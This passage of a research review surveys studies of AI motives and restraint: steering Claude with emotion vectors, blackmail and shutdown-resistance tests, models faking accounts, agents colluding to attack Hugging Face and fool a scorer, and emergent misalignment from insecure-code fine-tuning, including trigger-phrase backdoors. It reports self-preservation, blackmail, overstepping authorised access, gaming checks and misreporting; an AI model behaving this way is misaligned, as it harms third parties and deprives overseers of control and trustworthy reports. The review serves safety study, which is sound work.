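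These correlations could have arisen without the vectors influencing any choice, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested for influence by *steering* the model, which means adding a vector to its activations while it runs. They steered it as it processed the descriptions of half the activities, and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an activity that had been level with another would now win about 77% of comparisons after steering with "blissful" and 15% after steering with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector closely followed its original correlation.

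This is good evidence that the patterns affect what the model chooses, though it does not show exactly how. Adding "hostile" to the description of an activity might make the model less inclined towards it or make the activity seem hostile. The model also only had to state its choices, not carry them out.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The researchers then steered the model in situations where it could do harm. One was an existing test in which an AI email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and finds material it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The "desperate" vector spiked when the model reasoned about how little time was left, and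 fell when it returned to routine emails.

Steering changed the outcome. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give the rates: blackmail rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they steered the other way. The results for two other emotions bear directly on restraint:

- Anger: a moderate increase produced more blackmail. A large one made the model reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, which threw away its leverage.
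- Nervousness: weakening this vector also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost an inhibition.

Cheating followed a similar pattern. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt and spiked as the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. Strengthening "calm" reduced cheating. Suppressing "calm" and strengthening "desperate" increased it equally, but with different effects on the model's writing. When "calm" was suppressed, the text was full of outbursts in capital letters. When "desperate" was strengthened, the written reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical.

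Simply making models calm and happy would be a mistake. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust notes in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* that the "happy", "loving" and "calm" patterns also led to sycophancy, with the model agreeing with users who were wrong.

*Gemotions*, an informal project, tried to repeat the blackmail experiment on another model, Gemma4-31B, and found much weaker effects. The model chose blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with added desperation and 82% with added calm. The high starting rate left little room for an increase but plenty for a fall. With 100 runs in each condition, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four percentage points. The large effects in Claude may be specific to that model or to the way its researchers steered it.

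Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call *functional emotions*, patterns of behaviour like those of a person under an emotion, produced by the model's internal representations of that emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting pattern of activity that amounts to the Assistant's mood. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text at that point, so while the model writes a story, they may reflect a character's emotions. The model can still use earlier parts of the conversation as a record of what has happened.

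The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the term "functional emotions" is too generous. In their view, a human emotion temporarily reorganises the whole mind: fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Claude's network performs the same fixed sequence of computations whichever emotion vector is active, so they conclude that it has learned concepts of emotions and uses them like any other information. They add that each emotion has a single stable pattern in Claude, while the same emotion produces varying activity in the human brain.

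Their objection is strongest against the idea that Claude has fear or guilt as people do. It does less to reduce the practical worry, since a threatening email affects its recipient the same way whether or not an emotion reorganised the sender's mind.

### Dull work and pointless effort

Emotions are not the only traits that limit human behaviour. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked whether models also show something like boredom or discouragement. They tested five older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each of 1,305 small tasks, they asked the model to rate its motivation from 0 to 100.

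The models' ratings covered the whole scale, although assistants trained to be helpful might be expected to rate every task highly. They gave low ratings to repetitive tasks, such as counting from one to a billion. When the researchers asked again, the second ratings correlated with the first at about 0.88. When a model consistently chose one of two tasks, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other, on average, in a separate session. Ratings also correlated moderately with the quality of the work, at 0.33 to 0.41.

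The researchers then added a sentence before some tasks, telling the models that the task was probably too difficult and that effort would make no real difference. The models' ratings fell, their answers became shorter and the work showed less effort. Given a choice, the models strongly avoided tasks introduced this way. Promising a $1,000 reward made them more likely to choose a task but did not reliably improve the result. For every model except Llama, threatening a loss of money had a stronger effect than promising a gain, a bias that psychologists also find in people.

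Some of this has a simpler explanation than motivation. The discouraging sentence ended by saying there was "no point in trying hard", which a model could have followed as an instruction. Counting to a billion is also practically impossible for a chatbot, so a low rating may reflect inability as much as reluctance. And because each experiment ran in a separate session, none could show a model tiring over a day's work.

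Nahum and colleagues tested whether the ratings resembled human ones by having 162 people judge how motivating 60 of the tasks would be. Some participants judged for a typical person and others for a typical AI system. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the judgements for a person and at 0.39 with those for an AI system, although the two sets of judgements had no significant correlation with each other. For example, participants expected people to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems to be indifferent, but the models gave it high ratings. The researchers suggest, but have not yet tested, that models may learn human motivation from pretraining and the conventional idea of AI motivation from later training.

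A larger study from August 2026 makes it less likely that these preferences were a quirk of older systems. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models and required them to carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing lists, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be helpful but unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, and the training objectives did not explain many of the preferences.

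One of these preferences is for what Wang and colleagues call "leisure", meaning tasks whose ideal answers resemble what the model writes when left to write freely. This may have little to do with human leisure, since a model trained to produce probable text might favour such tasks merely because their answers are already the most probable ones.

### What models inherit

Models clearly inherit human concepts of motives. According to Anthropic, Claude's emotion vectors were already present after pretraining, and post-training changed how readily each one activates. For example, it made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Models also inherit some tendencies to act on these concepts, at least in situations like those where people would. The evidence for these tendencies is moderately good, but the strongest of it comes from a single model.

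Models don't acquire all human motives equally. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that models also represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort, but note that assistants rarely express these states outside role-play. Models' aversion to tedium affects their choices, but none of these experiments shows a model getting tired. The evolved constraints that depend on a body running low on resources seem to influence models least.

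Part of the disagreement about all this comes from running together three different claims:

- Representing a motive: the system has an internal pattern that tracks the motive and helps it predict behaviour. A novelist represents a murderer's rage in this sense.
- Acting as if moved by a motive: the pattern changes what the system itself does, in roughly the way the motive would change a person's behaviour.
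- Having a motive: the system itself wants something, and continues to want it when the text in front of it changes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 meets the first condition, and the steering experiments are good evidence that it meets the second. The third is much harder to establish. Rust points out that "memory" can mean either the experience of remembering or just the storage of information, and that nobody thinks a laptop experiences anything when it retrieves a photograph. A motive might similarly influence what a machine does without any feeling. But even a motive without feeling would have to persist, and the emotion vectors' activations don't persist as the text changes.

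It is also unclear whether a motive would belong to the model or to a character it plays. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the view that the model is a simulator and not a mind, so any motives belong to its characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this view. It tested 15 personas on Gemma-3-27B and selected several that measurably changed the model's preferences among 500 tasks. If a paragraph of instructions can change what a system prefers, the preference belongs at least partly to the character.

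Heylighen denies that current models have motives in the third sense. He grants that they can imitate human value judgements very accurately when a situation is described in words. But he calls the results *acquired preferences*, in contrast to the *inherent values* of living things. An animal's values constantly regulate its body, which gives them a persistence and force that a model's preferences lack when it isn't interacting with users.

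The blackmail experiment makes this distinction less reassuring than he thinks. A model with no inherent will to survive could still threaten someone if a description of its situation is enough to make it behave like a desperate person.

### Could imitated restraint fail where imitated desperation does not?

If a model acquires both human drives and human restraints from its training text, they might balance each other as they do in most people. Claude's network has a "guilty" vector as well as a "desperate" one. Blackmail increased when researchers weakened the "nervous" vector, which suggests that imitated hesitation already prevents some harm. But there are reasons to suspect that imitation reproduces drives better than restraints.

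A single lapse can cause harm, so a model's restraint has to work every time. If it holds in 99 out of 100 tempting situations, and the situations are independent, the chance that it holds through 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model that imitates conscience almost perfectly can still fail often when millions of people use it, and even a crude and rare imitation of desperation can do damage.

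The circumstances of a task may also favour desperation. A failed test, a deadline or a shrinking budget appears in the text just when the model has to decide what to do, and each new failure adds another reminder. In one long coding session, the "desperate" vector activated when Claude noted in its reasoning how much of its token allowance it had used. But the text may not mention the person a shortcut would hurt. In humans, guilt can make up for this because it lasts. Someone who has cheated may lie awake over it and confess the next day, whereas a model that starts a new conversation usually has no record of what it did.

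Finally, post-training can treat the two unequally. An automatic check that misses cheating gives it full credit, so training reinforces whatever led the model to cheat and discourages whatever made it hesitate.

However, the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone in these scenarios, although its training text contained as much desperation as the early version's. Developers can evidently strengthen restraint in situations like those they test. Researchers could test whether this restraint is as robust as desperation by steering a model with "guilty" and "desperate" at equal strength and seeing which affects its behavior more in situations its training did not cover.

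## Do today's AI agents show restraint when pursuing a task?

An inhibition is only useful if it holds when it gets in the way of a task. To test this in AI agents, researchers have mainly given them simulated jobs and then threatened them with shutdown or replacement. In an unplanned incident in July 2026, agents broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

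In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, an AI email assistant can blackmail an executive who is about to replace it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes how the researchers tested 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They gave each model an ordinary business goal and access to a fictional company's email, and deliberately removed the less harmful ways of reaching the goal. Most models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar.

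Explicitly instructing the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made both behaviours less common but did not eliminate either. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. This is evidence against the models only playing along with an obvious fiction, but it also means that a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in its work. Anthropic had not seen such blackmail in ordinary use.

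### Interfering with a shutdown

Palisade Research, an independent group, ran a simpler test in May 2025. Models had to solve a series of maths problems, and a message warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. According to Chin, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the shutdown go ahead.

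One added sentence prevented about nine in ten of o3's violations. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that such a test mostly measures how a model handles contradictory instructions, since the model has to finish the problems and also shut down. They suggest comparing it with a harmless conflict, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is not evidence that it wants to survive.

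In October 2025, Palisade tightened the wording so that the instruction to accept shutdown overrode every other instruction. Resistance fell but did not disappear in most models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. Contradictory instructions cannot easily explain the remaining resistance. Models also resisted more when the researchers told them they would never run again.

### Faking a profit

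Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, gave four models the job of managing a company's accounts. They told each model that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal, and made clear that its work might go unchecked. Each model reported on five years of accounts, with profits in the first two years and losses in the last three. The researchers repeated this five times per model.

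All 40 reports on the profitable years were accurate. Of the 60 reports on loss-making years, 31 showed a false profit, and in 23 of those cases the model also overwrote the original data. False reports became more common as the losses continued, from 7 of 20 in the first loss-making year to 14 of 20 in the third. When the researchers showed them the evidence, three of the four models denied changing anything.

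The profitable years show that the models could do the arithmetic, but the models had no reason to fake a profit in those years. A loss-making year with no threat of dismissal would be a better control, because a model might also invent a profit just to please the board.

Lu and colleagues wrote 1,000 short scenarios and tested 20 models on them. Each scenario offered a choice between an ethical option that might lead to the AI's shutdown and a harmful one that would preserve it. They asked each model for a "superficial thought" to show users and an "inner thought" to hide from everyone, with a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in 2.9% of its inner thoughts, but refused to answer about a third of the time.

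The prompt asked for one thought to show and another to hide, which strongly encourages the gap in GPT-5-Chat's answers that looks like hypocrisy. The researchers do not claim that the hidden thoughts are the models' real ones. In a follow-up, they asked three smaller models for a single thought, then added a reminder that the most important thing was to fulfil the mission and that after a shutdown the model would be "an inactive, useless entity".

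| Model | Harmful choices in the hidden thought | Harmful choices in a single thought | Single thought, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 6.3% | 14.1% |

All three models chose the harmful option much less often when the prompt did not ask for a secret, and more often when it stressed the mission. These changes to the prompt had such large effects that no single percentage can describe how often a model misbehaves under threat.

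### Are the tests too contrived?

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to make sentences. When he went through the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see.

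In the same way, researchers can write a scenario that leads a model to the behaviour they are looking for. Summerfield and colleagues note that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Such a test shows that a model can blackmail someone, but not how often it would. Summerfield and colleagues add that playing a gangster convincingly doesn't make an actor likely to hurt anyone.

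The criticism is right about the rates, but comparing the agent to an actor is less reassuring when the agent has access to a real company's email.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a scenario with no threat to the model itself. An agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would, in its view, remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader has overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

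Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Only one other model concealed its interference, in a single run. But many models interfered openly, blocking or altering the experiment without permission and telling the team afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.

Those models acted on an ethical objection but lacked the restraint to leave the decision to the people in charge. The rates are not a fair ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test.

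### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a piece of test software. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

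OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them made contact, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its target programs.

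Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about an automatic scorer so that they could fool it. She had expected to find them trying to steal the answers, but they already had a way of producing the right answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

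METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. For about 30, the main motive was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

The agents were wrong about how they would be scored. OpenAI was not checking how they obtained their answers, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they spent days on a break-in that they did not need for full marks.

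The agents also went ahead despite recognising the limits of their task. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Some agents expressed ethical doubts in their reasoning, but these very rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also describes an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

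These findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents made mistakes, and the investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. About 95% of the attackers ran on a single research model. OpenAI describes that model as highly persistent and never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

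METR also says that other companies' agents have reportedly improvised message boards in other incidents. So unauthorised contact between agents is probably not limited to OpenAI's research model, though this alone does not show that other agents would join an attack.

### Do agents ever tire or give up?

The agents in METR's account showed little sign of fatigue. Some ran for several days. The agents' activity fell sharply on 12 July, but only because many runs ended at the same moment, and METR thinks something outside the agents probably stopped them.

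The agents did drop some projects. One agent that had been coordinating much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing it could use, although its run may simply have ended. After an experiment permanently ended another agent's run, the others warned each other not to repeat the experiment. These reactions resemble boredom and pain, but neither gave the agents a reason to spare Hugging Face.

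Several agents ended their own runs early because they had volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would collect information for the other agents. One hesitated, citing in its reasoning a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining compute budget, but decided that the information was worth more to the others. An agent with a strong survival instinct would be very unlikely to agree to this.

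Earlier models were more likely to stop before finishing a task. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, found that models wrote more reasoning as puzzles became harder, but beyond a certain difficulty they wrote less, even though they were well below their length limit. Critics replied that some models had stopped to keep their answers short, because a full list of moves would be too long to write out.

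In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending-machine business for months. Even the better models failed in some runs. In one, a Claude model decided that the business had closed and tried to report to the FBI that it was still being charged a daily fee. The failures showed no clear connection with when a model's working memory filled up, so they look more like confusion that builds on itself than like a resource running out.

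Nahum and colleagues found that models wrote shorter answers after reading in the prompt that effort was pointless. These models are closer to a person who gives up, but it took a sentence in the prompt to discourage them. None of these results shows that long work by itself makes a model want to stop.

### Four explanations

Four explanations of this behaviour make different predictions.

- Missing inhibitions: if a model has nothing like guilt or fear, it should cause harm whenever harm helps with its task, whatever character it plays.
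- Imitation of human stories: if a model is continuing a familiar plot, it should behave worst in dramatic settings, and training it on different stories should change what it does.
- Reward for success at any cost: if training has rewarded a model for good results however it got them, it should cheat for a better score even when nothing threatens it.
- Ambiguous instructions: if a model has misunderstood conflicting orders, it should behave well once the orders are clear.

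Ambiguous instructions explain much of o3's behavior in the shutdown test, but they don't explain why Grok 4 continued to interfere when the order to accept shutdown had explicit priority. They also don't explain the attack on Hugging Face, where the instructions were clear and the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking them.

The best evidence for imitation comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed people. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The researchers suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories.

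They tested this by training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, mixed with invented stories about well-behaved AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This strongly supports imitation as one cause of the blackmail. Imitation seems a weaker explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, because fictional machines that fight to survive don't usually sacrifice themselves to learn how a test is marked. But fiction also has many machine collectives, so imitation may have influenced how the agents cooperated.

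The same network showed more restraint when given one character's name than another's, which is also evidence that it did not lack inhibitions entirely. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools, so it learned restraint as a chatbot but not as an agent.

Training experiments suggest that AI models learn restraint better when they are taught the ethical reasons for it. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests, but this reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Anthropic reports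 that Claude Opus 4.5, which it trained with such methods, scored 0% on the tests, though it warns that other situations could still produce harmful behaviour.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had an inhibition that was too weak to stop them. Their reasoning included doubts that counted against the attack, but something else outweighed them.

The most likely explanation is training that rewards success. According to Chin, Palisade suggested that reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems may teach models to work around obstacles, including instructions. Summerfield and colleagues accept one striking example, in which o3 played chess against a much stronger program and tried to tamper with the position in 74% of games. This is hard to explain as self-preservation, because losing at chess does not threaten a model's existence. The preoccupation with the scorer in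 July also fits the training explanation better than any of the others.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that rewards were not the main cause of Claude's blackmail, partly because further reinforcement learning made their models better behaved. But their training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result does not rule out that tasks rewarding only success make models behave worse. They acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

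METR did not investigate how the July behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning reinforced such behaviour. Outside researchers cannot easily investigate this themselves for the July case, because OpenAI has deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it.

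## Can designers predict or read such a system's reasoning?

OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would attack Hugging Face. Cotra, who investigated afterwards, knew what the agents had done but at first guessed wrong about why.

People who say that a system is predictable or understandable may have any of these abilities in mind:

- Predicting an outcome: knowing where the system's actions will lead, such as who will win a game.
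- Predicting an action: knowing what the system will do next, such as which piece it will move.
- Explaining the reasoning: knowing what process inside the system produced the action.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others: explaining how a system chooses, predicting the outcome, and predicting its next action. Deep Blue's programmers could explain how it chose its moves and could expect it to win, but they could not predict its next move. A waiter may know that a regular customer will order the fish without knowing why.

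### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an expected score, in which a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If a player's rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 per game, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. Anyone who knows the two ratings can make this forecast, even without knowing how the pieces move.

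Predicting the moves is much harder. When the novelist Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, his editor told him that nobody could write that story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the website LessWrong, applies the point to chess. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it does by making the same moves. Programmers who build a superhuman chess player therefore give up the ability to foresee its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification "without machine aid", since a programmer can always run a second copy of the program and see what it does.

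Small errors also add up over a game. An observer with a 50% chance of guessing each of Deep Blue's moves would guess all of them in a 40-move game about once in a trillion attempts.

Yudkowsky developed Vinge's point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. He still expects Kasparov to win, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and believes Kasparov is good at it.

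A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* shows that the expectation that Deep Blue will win does not come from forecasts of single moves. Suppose an observer gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a 5% chance. If a program that picks one of the 20 at random replaces Deep Blue, the observer's forecast for the next move stays the same, but the observer now expects the program to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue probably means that the observer has overlooked something, whereas a strange move by the random program is probably a blunder.

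A system that keeps correcting its course towards a known target has a predictable result, even if it has little intelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and the number of guests.

But ability makes an outcome easier to predict only for those who know the goal. If someone had secretly paid Kasparov to lose, Yudkowsky's forecast would have failed, and Kasparov's skill would only have helped him make the loss look real. Developers of language models do not write down the model's goal, so they cannot rely on the kind of forecast that works for Deep Blue.

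### What the formal limits prove

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) uses a proof by contradiction to argue that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If someone could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

At most, Yampolskiy's proof rules out predicting every decision exactly. A chess beginner, for example, can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. The proof also doesn't account for people using machines to help them predict. Yampolskiy allows that people could predict a superintelligence better than chance. He quotes Bostrom's argument that its creators could influence its values, and that anyone who knew those values could predict much of what the world would become.

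Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible does not follow from the proof. Stockfish is unpredictable in his sense, but it can only produce chess moves, which cannot hurt anybody. Limits on what a system can do may keep people safe even when they cannot predict what it will choose. Such limits are harder to enforce on an agent that can use other computers, as OpenAI discovered in July.

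Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "attack". For any program *P*, one can write a new program that runs *P* with its output hidden and prints "attack" as soon as *P* finishes. A checker that worked on every program could therefore be used to find out whether *P* ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

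The theorem implies very little about any particular program. Programmers often prove that a given program will behave as they intend, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues did this for CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions.

A language model also differs from the programs in Turing's proof, because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each word fragment and then stops. In principle, someone could learn everything it does by trying every possible input, but a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments allows 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 fragments each, which is too many to test. A proof that avoided testing every prompt would still need a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody has a mathematical definition of deceiving a user. Rice's theorem would still hold if networks were small and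 tidy, so it does not explain why developers find present models hard to predict.

Yampolskiy also mentions Stephen Wolfram's proposal that the only way to learn what some programs will do is to run them. Yet the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some such systems if they ignored the small details. This resembles the chess example, in which an observer can forecast the result but not the moves.

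### Why training makes foresight harder

A programmer who writes code to sort a list of names chooses every step and can trace a mistake to the line that caused it. The developers of a neural network choose only its general structure, training data and rewards. Many different mechanisms may do equally well on the training examples but behave differently on other inputs.

In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier badly, using pictures in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. The classifier learned to detect snow, so it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The researchers showed its answers on ten pictures to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Only 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause, but 25 did after the researchers highlighted the parts of the picture that the classifier relied on.

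The alternatives are harder to imagine with a language model, because training can change traits that have no obvious connection with the examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that people would describe one such training task as producing insecure code, and its effect as "being generally evil".

### The insecure-code experiment

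Betley and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with archaic bird names, discovered emergent misalignment by accident and reported it in February 2025. They collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and an AI replies with code that hackers could exploit. Nothing in the examples revealed that the code was unsafe. The researchers then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o and other models on the examples. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset.

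The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

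Several comparisons narrowed down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* lists the main ones:

- With the same requests but secure code, the model did not become malicious.
- With the same insecure code but users who asked for it for educational purposes, it did not become malicious either.
- With only 500 different examples, the effect was small.
- When the examples contained insecure code only after a certain trigger phrase, the model was malicious only when the phrase appeared.

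The last result implies that testing could miss such faults, because the model would seem normal to a tester who does not know the phrase.

Model size also mattered, and the larger model did worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and smaller model, gave malicious answers less often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked it to answer in code.

The way the effect was discovered suggests that it was hard to foresee. The researchers had been studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. They asked the fine-tuned model to rate the security of its code out of 100, and it answered 15. When they asked how well its aims matched human values, it answered 40. That low score led them to look for misbehaviour. At the suggestion of Betley's wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, they asked the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. The malicious answers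 appeared only when they tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

Before publishing, they also asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder, the respondents rated the actual results as highly surprising, particularly the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The survey shows that the discoverers were not unusually naive, though calling a result surprising is not the same as failing to forecast it.

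### Explanations that came later

In hindsight, the result fits the persona selection model. A character who secretly puts security holes in a customer's software is probably malicious in other ways, while a teacher who writes the same code for a lesson is not.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into very many simpler patterns called *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad data, and tested them by steering. Among the ten with the strongest effect on malicious behaviour, the most powerful was one the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned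 models much less malicious. In some cases, its activity was a warning sign before ordinary testing revealed any misbehaviour.

The OpenAI researchers also produced the effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning also produced it when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers take this result as a sign that the malicious character was already represented in the network and that training could easily bring it out.

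Pretraining text is its most likely source. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated similar features in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering with single features made normal models give malicious answers in up to 62% of cases.

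Some of these findings have not held up well. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported that 200 good examples were enough to undo the damage from insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, further training could repeatedly turn the models malicious and back again. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of the change.

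There is also some doubt about what the tests measure. *Position* (2026) describes two models fine-tuned on harmless preferences, one on unusual tastes in art and the other on a liking for toilet humour. An automatic grader classed 5.9% of the first model's coherent replies as misaligned, and 4.5% of the second's. Another team had found 4.0% after training on deliberately harmful code. Harmless data may be able to corrupt a model, as the researchers conclude, but the grader may also be misclassifying odd answers as malicious.

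Higher rates are harder to dismiss in this way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% for three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that rates can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the reason for such broad effects is still contested.

### Can anyone forecast it now?

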